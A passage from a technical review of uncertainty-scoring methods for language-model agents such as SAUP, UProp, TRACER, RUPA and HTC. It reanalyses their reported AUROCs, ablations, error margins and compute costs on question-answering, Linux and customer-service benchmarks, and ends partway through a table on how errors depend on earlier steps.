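The older theory does not transfer directly to language-model agents. Lin and colleagues point out that classical POMDP methods assume a known model of how the world changes and what the agent will observe. A language-model agent has no such explicit model, and its reasoning may also be wrong. Dong and colleagues obtain the agent's beliefs by prompting the model for probabilities, and they keep the calculation manageable by allowing only questions with a fixed set of answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a small set of guesses about the user's intent, weighted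 by how well each fits the conversation, and look only one exchange ahead.

If those beliefs are wrong, the agent may never ask the question that would correct them. Suppose all of the customer's earlier flights were on Fridays, so the agent is certain that they want Friday again. It then estimates the value of asking at zero, even if all four dates are equally likely. An answer can also remove doubt without making the agent right. If an American customer writes "03/04", meaning 4 March, and the agent reads it as 3 April, its doubt falls to zero and it books the wrong day.

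## What the authors' own experiments found

The SAUP and UProp papers both report experiments, but Oh and colleagues did not test their score. In the experiments, agents worked through questions or tasks, and the researchers measured how well different uncertainty scores ranked failures above successes. The agents used models released in 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

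### SAUP: counting every step, then weighting the steps

Zhao and colleagues tested agents built on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, two open models from Meta, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used three sets of questions:

- 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one source
- ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, for a total of 570
- 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, where the agent has to work out for itself which facts it needs

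The agents could search Wikipedia for HotpotQA and StrategyQA, and Google for MMLU.

SAUP scores each step with a form of normalised entropy. We can therefore measure the effect of counting every step by comparing the final step's score with an equally weighted root mean square of the scores from all steps. Any further gain comes from SAUP's weights. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

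| Score | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy, final step only | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.607 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.742 | 0.617 | 0.645 |
| All steps, position weights | 0.753 | 0.628 | 0.681 |
| All steps, distance weights | 0.754 | 0.634 | 0.790 |
| All steps, learned weights | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.793 |

Counting every step adds 0.04 to 0.05 on each dataset. The learned weights add less than 0.03 on HotpotQA and MMLU but 0.15 on StrategyQA, so most of the evidence for situational weights comes from the 229 StrategyQA questions.

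The gain from counting every step also depends on the baseline. On StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B, the equally weighted root mean square over all steps scores 0.629, clearly better than normalised entropy (0.557) but only slightly better than semantic entropy (0.610). Learned weights raise the score to 0.783. With Llama 3 8B, the equally weighted score (0.584) is worse than semantic entropy (0.599).

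With GPT-4o, counting every step adds at most 0.013 on any dataset. On HotpotQA, the final step alone scores 0.772, learned weights score 0.778, equal weights score 0.782, and position weights do best at 0.797. Zhao and colleagues give no results for semantic entropy with GPT-4o, although it was the strongest single-step baseline in five of the six tests with Llama models.

The abstract's claim of an "up to 20%" improvement in AUROC fits the largest margin over the best single-step baseline (0.787 against 0.599, on StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B) if "20%" means percentage points.

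#### What the labels add

The learned weights come first in seven of the nine tests. In six of those seven, they lead the next best weights by 0.01 or less, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that they beat the other weights "by a clear margin". On StrategyQA with Llama 3 70B, plain distances do better (0.809 against 0.783). Averaged over all nine tests, the learned weights lead plain distances by 0.009, a small gain for a method that requires labelling the states of training runs by hand.

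The paper does not describe how the labelled runs were separated from the test questions. Any overlap would make the learned weights look better than they are. It could not explain the large gain on StrategyQA, however, because plain distances, which use no labels, produce nearly the same gain.

SAUP does not report an AUROC for the distances alone. It multiplies each step's uncertainty by a distance-based weight, which raises the average AUROC on StrategyQA from 0.645 to 0.790. That higher score could come mostly from the distances, which might have reached 0.79 without the uncertainties. If they did, the useful signal would be that the agent had strayed from the question, and the propagation of uncertainty would have little to do with the result.

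Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often the agents were right, which matters for yes-or-no questions because half of all blind guesses are correct. Suppose an agent knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest, and so is right 70% of the time. A score that identified every guess would have an AUROC of only 0.79, because it could not separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. SAUP's AUROCs on StrategyQA are about that high. Either the agents were right more than 70% of the time, or many of their errors were not guesses and the distances helped to detect them.

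They attribute the large gain on StrategyQA to the dataset's difficulty, arguing that harder questions lead to longer runs in which more uncertainty accumulates. Without accuracy figures or average run lengths, a reader can't check this.

On StrategyQA, Zhao and colleagues also tried two neural networks, an LSTM and a small Transformer, in place of the hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model did well with few labelled runs, while the neural networks improved with more.

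### UProp against averaged entropy

Duan and colleagues tested five models on the 144 Linux tasks in AgentBench and on 200 randomly chosen StrategyQA questions. For each task, the agent did one run in which it always chose the most likely next token, and this run determined success or failure. The uncertainty scores came from ten other runs, in which the agent sampled tokens with some randomness.

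The UProp paper compares its method with seven single-step scores. For a fair comparison, it calculates each baseline from the same samples as UProp, averages the score over the steps of each run, and then averages the results over the ten runs. Predictive entropy, which UProp also uses for its intrinsic part, was the best of the seven on average.

| Model | Linux tasks: entropy | Linux tasks: UProp | StrategyQA: entropy | StrategyQA: UProp |
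|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.542 | 0.544 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.623 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.760 | 0.814 | 0.669 | 0.766 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.724 | 0.767 | 0.559 | 0.607 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.707 | 0.704 | 0.573 | 0.617 |
| Mean | 0.748 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.628 |

UProp is ahead in eight of the ten comparisons. It falls slightly behind on the Linux tasks with Qwen2.5 72B and loses to semantic entropy on StrategyQA with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Google's Gemma accounts for about half of the total gain on each benchmark, and UProp has almost no advantage over averaged entropy with the two OpenAI models.

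All the scores do much better on the Linux tasks than on StrategyQA, where UProp's 0.628 is not far above chance. Lucky guesses may partly explain the gap. The models answered 73% of the StrategyQA questions correctly on average but completed only 34% of the Linux tasks.

Duan and colleagues also describe a test on 500 HotpotQA questions and list HotpotQA among the benchmarks in their abstract, but the preprint's tables include no AUROC for it.

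#### Rejecting uncertain answers

A user could discard the most uncertain answers and keep the rest. Duan and colleagues measured how well this works on StrategyQA with the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC), which is the accuracy of the remaining answers averaged over all rejection rates. Rejecting answers at random would leave accuracy unchanged on average, so an uninformative uncertainty score has an AUARC equal to the model's overall accuracy.

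UProp averaged 76.4%, compared with 75.1% for predictive entropy and an overall accuracy of 73.3%. A perfect ranking would reach about 96%, so UProp gained roughly 3 of a possible 22 points over the overall accuracy. It did best with Qwen2.5, where it beat the strongest baseline by 2.6 points. Predictive entropy did better than UProp with GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-4.1 Nano, UProp's 68.5% was below the model's overall accuracy of 69.1%, so rejecting at random would have done about as well.

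### What the ablation measures

Duan and colleagues ran an ablation on the Linux tasks, removing part of their method to see how much it contributed. The next table compares the results with the averaged entropy from their main experiment.

| Score | GPT-4.1 Nano | Mean of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Full UProp | 0.781 | 0.771 |
| UProp without the extrinsic part | 0.726 | 0.718 |
| UProp without the intrinsic part | 0.770 | 0.740 |
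| Averaged predictive entropy | 0.768 | 0.748 |

Removing the extrinsic part lowers the AUROC by 4.4 to 6.7 points, depending on the model. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that the extrinsic part is essential. But the reduced version also does worse than averaged entropy with four of the five models, and by 3 points on average.

This is odd because the reduced version ought to be almost the same thing as averaged entropy. Without an extrinsic part, UProp's normalisation divides the total entropy by the number of steps, which gives a plain average. Two differences could explain the gap:

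- By default, UProp averages only the sampled runs that end in the same answer as the main run, while the baseline averages all ten. The runs that UProp drops show that the agent's answers disagree, and they may well have higher entropy.
- Duan and colleagues may have left out the normalisation in the ablation. The reduced version would then add up the entropies, and its ranking would depend heavily on run length.

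If dropping runs is the cause, the full version of UProp has the same weakness and might improve with all ten runs. Duan and colleagues don't report testing this.

In either case, the drop of about 5 points overstates what the extrinsic part adds. About 3 of those points only bring UProp level with averaged entropy, which can be computed from the same samples, so UProp's advantage is about 2 points. Even that advantage may not come from inherited uncertainty, because in the normalised score the extrinsic part only changes the weight of each step, mostly in favour of later ones. Averaged entropy with more weight on later steps, as in SAUP-P, would be a good control, but the preprint does not include it.

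The version without the intrinsic part must use a different formula, because the printed normalisation divides by the intrinsic uncertainty. If Duan and colleagues simply added up the extrinsic terms, using the kernel as printed, a five-step run would have ten terms of at most 9.2 nats each, totalling at most 92. A six-step run would have 15 terms of at least 6.9 nats each, totalling at least 103. Every six-step run would then look riskier than every five-step run, whatever the agent did. This could still produce a respectable AUROC, because a stuck agent tends to use more turns, and a run that exceeds the limit counts as a failure. The preprint does not report how well the number of steps alone would rank the runs.

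Duan and colleagues find that the extrinsic share of uncertainty rises over a run. It would rise to some extent even without the constant in the printed kernel, because the extrinsic sum gains a term at every step. If every decision had an intrinsic uncertainty of 1 and inherited 0.5 from each earlier decision, the extrinsic share would be 0% at step 1, 33% at step 2, 50% at step 3 and 67% at step 5, even though all decisions had the same influence.

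Extrinsic uncertainty made up a smaller share of the total at later steps for GPT-4.1 Nano than for the other models. Duan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of more stable decisions, but the share could also be small because the model's intrinsic uncertainty is large, which would mean it is less certain at each step.

### The mean and the root mean square

The two papers appear to disagree about how to average uncertainty across steps. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the root mean square outperformed the arithmetic mean in all nine tests, by 0.015 on average. Duan and colleagues calculated their seven baselines both ways and concluded that the root mean square is worse.

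Their own figures support this conclusion only for the Linux tasks, where each of the seven baselines has a lower average AUROC with the root mean square. On StrategyQA, six of the seven have a higher average AUROC with it, by 0.002 to 0.008. The exception is sentSAR, a form of entropy that takes the relevance of each sampled output into account. Its average AUROC falls from 0.585 to 0.521. StrategyQA is the only dataset for which both papers give results, and both mostly show a small advantage for the root mean square there.

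On a Linux machine, one very uncertain command may do little harm, because the agent sees the output and can try something else. The root mean square's sensitivity to such steps might then be a disadvantage. The differences are also small, and many could be due to chance.

### How much could be chance

Neither paper gives error margins, but a formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the standard error of an AUROC from its value and the number of cases. For an AUROC of A, with m failed runs and n successful ones, it is

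SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares this formula with a method that uses the raw data, on forty sets of results, and finds that the two agree closely.

GPT-4.1 Nano completed about 44 of the 144 Linux tasks. With those counts, UProp's AUROC of 0.781 has a standard error of about 0.04 and a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.86. On the 200 StrategyQA questions, the standard error for a typical model is closer to 0.05.

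The error of a difference between two scores can be smaller, because both scores rank the same runs and a lucky set of tasks helps both. If each score has a standard error SE, and the errors have a correlation of r, the difference has a standard error of

SE √(2(1 − r))

If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference between them is the same as that of a single score. If the correlation is 0.8, it is about 0.025 on the Linux tasks. UProp's advantage over averaged entropy with GPT-4.1 Nano is 0.013, about half that standard error. With a correlation of 0.8, Gemma is the only model whose gain is more than two standard errors on either benchmark.

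Averaging over five models removes some of the noise, but less than averaging over five separate sets of tasks would, because all the models worked on the same tasks. UProp gained 0.023 and 0.035 on average and scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, so a small but real advantage is plausible.

An experiment would have to be much larger to settle the matter. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases researchers need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two tests, one of which has an AUROC of 0.80. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes 909 to 3,709 cases in each group, depending on the type of data and how closely the two tests agree, while a difference of 0.10 takes 36 to 142. The Linux benchmark provides about 49 successes and 95 failures for an average model.

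SAUP's largest gains are well outside this margin. If the agents got 70% of the StrategyQA questions right, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04. The gain of 0.154 from learned weights with Llama 3 70B would be nearly three standard errors even if the errors in the two AUROCs were uncorrelated. On HotpotQA, with 2,000 questions, the standard error is only about 0.01, so the gains with the two Llama models are probably real too. On MMLU it is at least 0.02, so the gains from learned weights with Llama 3 70B (0.023) and GPT-4o (0.014) could easily be due to chance.

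Even when the sampling error is small, a result may not carry over to another setting. *LProp* tests SAUP and UProp on StrategyQA with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. SAUP with distance weights has an AUROC of 0.507 with each model, and UProp has 0.462 and 0.519, so both are close to chance. In the original experiments, SAUP with distance weights scored between 0.755 and 0.809. The *LProp* test is not a replication, because one model passes its candidate answers to a receiver, which then sees further evidence. But the results suggest that SAUP's best result depends on the details of the agent.

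Duan and colleagues give no AUROC for HotpotQA, but *LProp* reports 0.653 for UProp with Qwen3-8B and 0.581 with Mistral-7B. SAUP does about as well with Qwen3-8B, at 0.648, but scores 0.430 with Mistral-7B, which means it tended to rate wrong answers as less uncertain than right ones.

### The cost of a score

At UProp's default settings, a five-step task takes about 500 generations, compared with five for a single run. Duan and colleagues estimate that the 144 Linux tasks take 1,200 turns in total, which implies about 120,000 generations for each model. They acknowledge that sampling may cause delays in real use.

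The baselines use the same samples as UProp, so the comparison between UProp and averaged entropy is fair in terms of compute. It does not show whether either method is worth 100 times the compute of a single run. Perplexity, which depends only on token probabilities, scores 0.715 on the Linux tasks against UProp's 0.771, but this figure too is an average over ten runs. The preprint does not report perplexity from a single run.

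UProp may work with fewer samples. When Duan and colleagues reduced either the number of runs or the number of samples per step to as few as two, keeping the other at ten, UProp still beat the baselines in most settings. With two runs and ten samples per step, a five-step task takes about 100 generations. Multiple runs have other uses, such as choosing the least uncertain of ten answers.

SAUP is far cheaper, because in the form that Zhao and colleagues first described, it needs only a single run of the agent.

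## Later methods and comparisons on tool-using agents

SAUP's original tests used questions with short answers, and UProp's added tasks on a Linux machine. Much of the later work uses τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests over many turns and a second language model plays the customer. The agent uses tools to look up and change company records, and it must follow a written policy. The benchmark has 50 tasks about airline bookings, 114 about retail orders and 114 about telecom faults. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, such as phone settings to switch on or off, so the agent must talk the customer through the repair. A program decides most outcomes by checking the final state of the database or the phone, though some retail tasks also need a language model's judgement.

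### Averages of token scores

Oh and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, a large open model, once on each retail and telecom task. They averaged each of three per-step scores over the run: token surprise, token entropy, and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC for each score.

| Model and domain | Success rate | Surprise | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
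| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Only GPT-4.1's telecom runs show a statistically significant correlation between score and outcome. Kimi's telecom figures look similar, but the model failed just four of the 114 tasks, so its AUROC of 0.664 has a standard error of about 0.15.

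In telecom, average uncertainty also fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than near the end of successful ones, which might happen when an agent is stuck in a loop.

Bouchard and Chauhan tested many more scores on five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3. They used all three τ²-bench domains and 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark. For scores based on token probabilities, they tried several rules for combining turns, and the choice of rule could reverse the result. For Qwen3.5-9B in telecom, the probability of the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn. For GPT-4o mini, the average token probability of the least certain turn had an AUROC of 0.72 in retail and 0.24 in telecom. A developer would need labelled runs from the same model and domain to know which rule to use.

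#### Scores below chance

*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the lowest AUROCs. In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B, the probability of the agent's output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.205 in the airline domain and 0.301 in retail. When a failed airline run was compared with a successful one, the model had assigned the higher probability to the failed run about four times in five.

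Random guessing would usually score within about 0.1 of 0.5 on 50 tasks. Ma and colleagues describe these results as close to random guessing, but a score of 0.205 is highly informative about the outcome, and reversing it would give 0.795.

Loops are a plausible cause, because repeated actions are easy to predict and the riskiest step in the failed runs that Ma and colleagues examined had an average repetition score of 0.98. A mix-up between confidence and uncertainty is also possible, since the same model and score reach 0.547 on τ²-bench in their main experiment.

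However, the pattern occurs elsewhere. Bouchard and Chauhan report 240 AUROCs for token-probability scores, of which 91 are below 0.5. For 21 of them, the whole 95% interval is below 0.5, whereas we would expect about six by chance if none of the scores were informative. Reversing the scores would not solve the problem, because the direction changes between domains even for the same model.

#### Counting the turns

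In Bouchard and Chauhan's results, the number of turns an agent takes predicts failure better than token-probability scores do. The turn count has an average AUROC of 0.66 over the fifteen combinations of model and τ²-bench domain. The best single token-probability score, used across all combinations, averages 0.53. Choosing the best score for each combination in hindsight would raise that average only to 0.62.

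Failed runs tend to be longer. In the airline domain, for example, MiniMax-M3 took 19 turns on average when it failed and 12 when it succeeded. Averaging over steps removes this information. However, the total number of turns is known only at the end of a run, and in GPT-4o mini's telecom runs the successes were longer. Still, counting turns needs no extra computation, and some more elaborate scores add little to it. Lin and colleagues similarly found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

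### Asking the model, or running it again

The other two families of scores that Bouchard and Chauhan tested worked better overall. In one, the model reads the transcript up to its own last action and judges whether it succeeded. On BFCL-v4, the probability the model assigned to "true" had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models. In the airline domain, the AUROC of the same score ranged from 0.23 to 0.66.

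The other family of methods runs the task three more times and measures how well the new runs agree with the original. The comparison can cover the types of action the agent took, its final messages, or the outcome, as judged by a second language model. For Qwen3.5-9B in the airline domain, judged agreement reached 0.87.

But an agent can fail the same way repeatedly. The judge found matching outcomes in 95% of pairs of successful τ²-bench runs, 22% of pairs with one success and one failure, and 40% of pairs of failed runs. GPT-4o mini succeeded at only 11% of telecom tasks, so most comparisons there were between two failures, and judged agreement had an AUROC of 0.34.

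| Kind of score | Extra work per task | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 |
| Model's judgement of its own run | One model call | 0.691 |
| Agreement between actions | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs, six comparisons by a small model | 0.603 |
| Agreement between outcomes | Three more runs, three calls to a judge | 0.686 |

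These means use the best score of each kind for each model and dataset, chosen after seeing the results, so a user who has to choose in advance should expect worse performance. The token scores probably benefit most from this selection, because that group has the most variants. Asking the model takes one extra call and gives nearly the same AUROC as three extra runs, so it is the obvious first choice when compute is limited.

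Token probabilities can be obtained without extra computation when a provider reveals them, but Oh and colleagues note that they are not consistently available for most leading models. This partly explains why the strongest models of late 2026 are missing from these tests. Bouchard and Chauhan had their agents write each action as plain text because the usual tool-calling interfaces did not give comparable probabilities for every model.

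They also tested whether resampling single decisions could replace resampling whole runs. Using GPT-4o mini in the airline domain, they kept each transcript fixed and sampled only the next action at each point, much as UProp does for its intrinsic part. Agreement between the sampled and actual actions had an AUROC of at most 0.588, compared with 0.647 for judged agreement between whole runs. Whole runs may be more informative because they include the consequences of each choice, but with only 12 successes among the 50 tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

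### Scoring the worst moments

TRACER, from Tayebati and colleagues, rates a run by its riskiest steps, and each step by the worst of four signs of trouble:

- **Surprising words.** TRACER averages the surprise of the tokens in a message, but leaves out common words, numbers and tokens that were very predictable.
- **Repetition.** It compares each of the agent's turns with recent ones and multiplies their similarity in meaning by the share of words they have in common.
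- **Odd tool results.** It measures the distance in meaning between a tool call and the result.
- **Odd replies.** It measures the same distance between the agent's message and the customer's answer.

The repetition measure multiplies similarity by word overlap to distinguish an agent stuck in a loop from one listing similar items. If an agent repeats itself with a similarity of 0.95 and a word overlap of 0.9, the product is 0.86. If it describes a second flight after a first, the similarity might still be 0.9, but a word overlap of 0.3 lowers the product to 0.27. Leaving out numbers seems riskier, because the mistake in a booking task may well be a wrong date or price.

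TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations of model and domain in tests on τ²-bench with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Its AUROC averaged 0.73, compared with 0.57 for normalised entropy and 0.56 for SAUP. SAUP beat normalised entropy in only one of the nine combinations.

TRACER has five adjustable settings: three scaling factors, the share of steps that count as riskiest, and the weight of the single worst step. Tayebati and colleagues tuned its variants on a separate set of runs. Normalised entropy has no comparable settings, so tuning may account for some of TRACER's lead. Taking the maximum of the four signs matters less, since the average AUROC was still 0.70 when Tayebati and colleagues added the signs together instead.

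The TRACER paper also measures how early each score would raise an alarm. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in retail, TRACER crossed its threshold within the first 20% of the run in 97% of failed runs, compared with 66% for semantic entropy. TRACER's AUROC in the same setting is 0.673, so an alarm that catches nearly every failure probably goes off in many successful runs too.

### Passing risk along a graph

SAUP and TRACER treat a run as a list of steps. Ma and colleagues' RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents) instead represents it as a graph, so that a step can inherit risk from earlier steps that seem related to it.

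1. Make a node for every event: a request, an action, a tool call or an observation.
2. Give each node its own uncertainty U. For the agent's outputs, this is predictive entropy. For observations, it depends on errors, empty results and contradictions.
3. Link the current step to recent events. A link can mean, for example, that the step follows an event directly, repeats it, continues it, tries an alternative or responds to an error.
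4. Give each link a weight, w = ρ × r × 0.8^(age − 1). Here r is a fixed strength for that type of link, ρ is a reliability factor, and age is the number of steps since the earlier event.
5. Take the weighted average G of the risks of the linked events, with an addition for steps whose text has moved away from the original request.
6. Add the step's own uncertainty to its inherited risk:

Rₜ = Uₜ + 0.7Gₜ + 0.3mₜ

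The last term, mₜ, is an average of all earlier risks, weighted towards recent ones. Rₜ is then included in this average at later steps.

Repetition has the highest strength, 0.95, and following the previous event has the lowest, 0.35. If step 3 repeats step 1 exactly and the reliability factors are equal, step 1 has a weight of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 and step 2 has a weight of 0.35, so step 1 gets 68% of the weight in the average.

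Unlike UProp's normalised score, RUPA carries early uncertainty forward into the risk of later steps. For example, if three steps have uncertainties of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and all are on topic and linked only to the step before, their risks are 1.5, 1.7 and 1.77. The last step has the highest risk despite having the lowest uncertainty.

RUPA's risk also grows with the length of the run. If every step has an uncertainty of 0.2, the first four risks are 0.2, 0.4, 0.57 and 0.73, whereas SAUP with equal weights would stay at 0.2. Some of RUPA's success could therefore come from counting steps indirectly. Ma and colleagues do not compare RUPA with a step count, and they do not say how the step risks combine into a score for the run.

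The links are also rough guesses at dependence, since RUPA finds them from similar text and from cue words such as "next", "instead" and "error". In the search for `echo-love`, the empty output of `which` would count as a warning sign and pass risk to the next step, whether the agent misread the output or understood it. The reliability factor gives more weight to types of link that vary more between runs, but it doesn't take into account which runs failed.

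#### What the graph adds

Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on τ²-bench, command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and GAIA, a set of open-ended questions for AI assistants. RUPA had the highest average AUROC for each of six open models, and the highest AUROC in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Its overall mean was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for TRACER, the next best.

An ablation with MiniMax-M2.7 tests the graph's contribution directly. The full method scores 0.718, compared with 0.689 without propagation and 0.681 with random links, so the right links seem to add about 0.04. But the reduced versions do suspiciously badly on a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends heavily on how many of the runs with the highest scores really failed. They get 0.64 to 0.66, below the 0.75 of plain entropy. Removing one part of a method should not normally make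 it worse than a simple baseline, so the ablation may exaggerate the graph's contribution.

Another test compared GAIA runs with similar entropy. Among the runs with the lowest entropy, entropy could not separate successes from failures, while RUPA had an AUROC of about 0.85. This is better evidence that a trajectory score can add useful information to per-step uncertainty, though it comes from part of one model's runs on one benchmark.

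### SAUP and UProp in other researchers' tests

The table lists the direct comparisons. In the first two sets of tests, the token score is an average of entropy over the run. In the last set, it is the best fixed token-probability score. The figures for Tayebati and colleagues are averages over the three τ²-bench domains.

| Tested by | Model | Benchmark and tasks | Token score | SAUP | UProp | Testers' own method |
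|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebati and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ²-bench, 279 | 0.601 | 0.586 | – | 0.700 |
| Tayebati and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ²-bench, 279 | 0.532 | 0.547 | – | 0.747 |
| Tayebati and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | τ²-bench, 279 | 0.568 | 0.558 | – | 0.732 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.5-27B | τ²-bench, number not given | 0.573 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 0.677 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B | τ²-bench, number not given | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.612 | 0.670 |
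| Ma and colleagues | Gemma 4 26B | τ²-bench, number not given | 0.712 | 0.731 | 0.718 | 0.756 |
| Ma and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | τ²-bench, number not given | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.887 | 0.877 |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B | τ²-bench, number not given | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.716 | 0.577 |
| Ma and colleagues | MiniMax-M2.7 | τ²-bench, number not given | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.728 |
| Ma and colleagues | Mean of the six | Terminal-Bench 2, number not given | 0.596 | 0.626 | 0.589 | 0.662 |
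| Ma and colleagues | Mean of the six | GAIA, number not given | 0.665 | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.743 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | Mean of five | τ²-bench, 278 | 0.530 | 0.434 (adapted) | – | – |

Tayebati et al. and Ma et al. each tested their own method and found that it beat SAUP on average. Bouchard and Chauhan had no competing trajectory score of their own, but their version of SAUP differs from the original. Ma et al. found no official code for SAUP or UProp, so they wrote their own from the papers.

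Across their three benchmarks, SAUP beat averaged entropy by 0.03. Tayebati and colleagues found no advantage, and in Bouchard and Chauhan's adaptation the best weights raised the average only from 0.426 to 0.434. These results are all far below the 0.15 gain that Zhao and colleagues found from weighting steps on StrategyQA.

UProp also beats averaged entropy by about 0.03 in Ma and colleagues' tests, about the same margin as in the original paper. Without GPT-OSS-120B, the lead falls to 0.02. The test may also be unfair to UProp, because Ma and colleagues used three samples per task for methods that rely on repeated sampling, while UProp's default is ten runs with ten samples at every step.

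In Tayebati and colleagues' experiments, TRACER beat SAUP on τ²-bench by 0.16, but when Ma and colleagues ran TRACER's published code on the same benchmark, both methods scored 0.66. The two groups used different models and may have implemented SAUP differently. TRACER's settings may also have suited the runs on which Tayebati and colleagues tuned them. No other group in the table has tested RUPA, so its results could drop similarly if one did.

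Even with a full pass through τ²-bench, each AUROC for a single model has a standard error of about 0.03, so many differences within a row are too small to interpret.

### Learning a probability from the whole run

SAUP, UProp, TRACER and RUPA produce scores that can rank runs but are not probabilities. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, train a small model to estimate the probability that a run succeeded. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), starts with 48 numbers that describe the token probabilities of a run. These cover how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, its level at the first and last steps, and the length of the run. Logistic regression then turns them into a probability:

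c = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of 48 numbers, w contains their weights, and b is a constant that raises or lowers every estimate. HTC learns w and b from runs with known outcomes. A reduced version pushes most weights to zero. Such a simple model suits small datasets. With 100 to 400 runs from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, HTC had a lower average error than neural networks, and its results varied less.

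The next table gives the expected calibration error, then the AUROC, on SimpleQA, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a very hard test across many subjects).

| Method | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step's token confidence | 0.101 / 0.699 | 0.424 / 0.614 | 0.686 / 0.604 |
| Last step, rescaled | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.436 / 0.628 |
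| Average of all steps | 0.110 / 0.692 | 0.414 / 0.649 | 0.685 / 0.551 |
| HTC, reduced version | 0.068 / 0.752 | 0.102 / 0.706 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

Averaging all the steps ranks runs better than using the last step alone on GPQA, but worse on the other two. HTC's AUROC is 0.04 to 0.09 higher than the last step's on all three, so the rest of the run contains information that is useful when a model can learn how to weight it. The most informative single feature usually came from the first or last step, while the reduced version most often kept features that measure changes between steps. Zhang and colleagues did not use SAUP or UProp as baselines.

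On HLE, the calibration error falls from 0.686 to 0.031, but the AUROC is only 0.644. Much of the improvement could come from learning that the agent is nearly always wrong, which requires no information about individual runs. The rescaled baseline cannot learn this because it uses temperature scaling, which in its standard form can move a confidence of 90% towards 50% but not below it, as HTC's constant b can. A fairer comparison would fit a logistic regression to the last step's confidence alone.

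A learned score need not use token probabilities. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin have a language model compare passages of an agent's reasoning and rank them from general to detailed. A classifier then uses the shape of the resulting curve to predict failure. It achieved an AUROC of 0.89 on SWE-agent, which repairs software. On a set of science problems, it was also better than run length alone at choosing which attempts to reject, regardless of the share rejected. The method did not work on GPQA's hardest questions or on the reasoning of Qwen3-30B.

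HTC can rank runs on a new task as well as a version trained on that task, even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated. A version trained on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs with an AUROC of 0.645, against 0.644 for one trained on HLE itself, but its calibration error was 0.504, against 0.031 for the HLE version. Training on more varied tasks helped. After training on seven datasets that did not include GAIA, HTC had a calibration error of 0.118 on GAIA, lower than the 0.142 of a version trained on GAIA itself. The GAIA version still ranked runs better, with an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647, and it used only about five of the 48 features. A developer who applies such a score to a new kind of task would therefore need some labelled runs from that task before treating "80%" as a real probability.

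## Direct measurements of how errors depend on earlier steps

A trajectory score can rank runs well even if it doesn't measure whether one mistake leads to another. To measure that, researchers have to label individual steps as right or wrong, then compare runs that began well with runs that did not.

The comparison can mislead when some tasks are harder than others. In the earlier mixture, no step affects any other, but half of all tasks have a 1% chance of error at every step and half have a 20% chance. The second step fails 9.5% of the time after a correct first step and 19% of the time after a failed one, because nearly all runs with a failed first step are on hard tasks.

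### Four questions in a row

Lin and colleagues first used a design that removes most of the ways one step could affect the next. They gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, either all in one context or each in its own. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or from TriviaQA. Each condition had 150 chains.

| Questions | Context | Right per question | All four right | Correlation between errors (95% interval) |
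|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Shared | 78.2% | 42.0% | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
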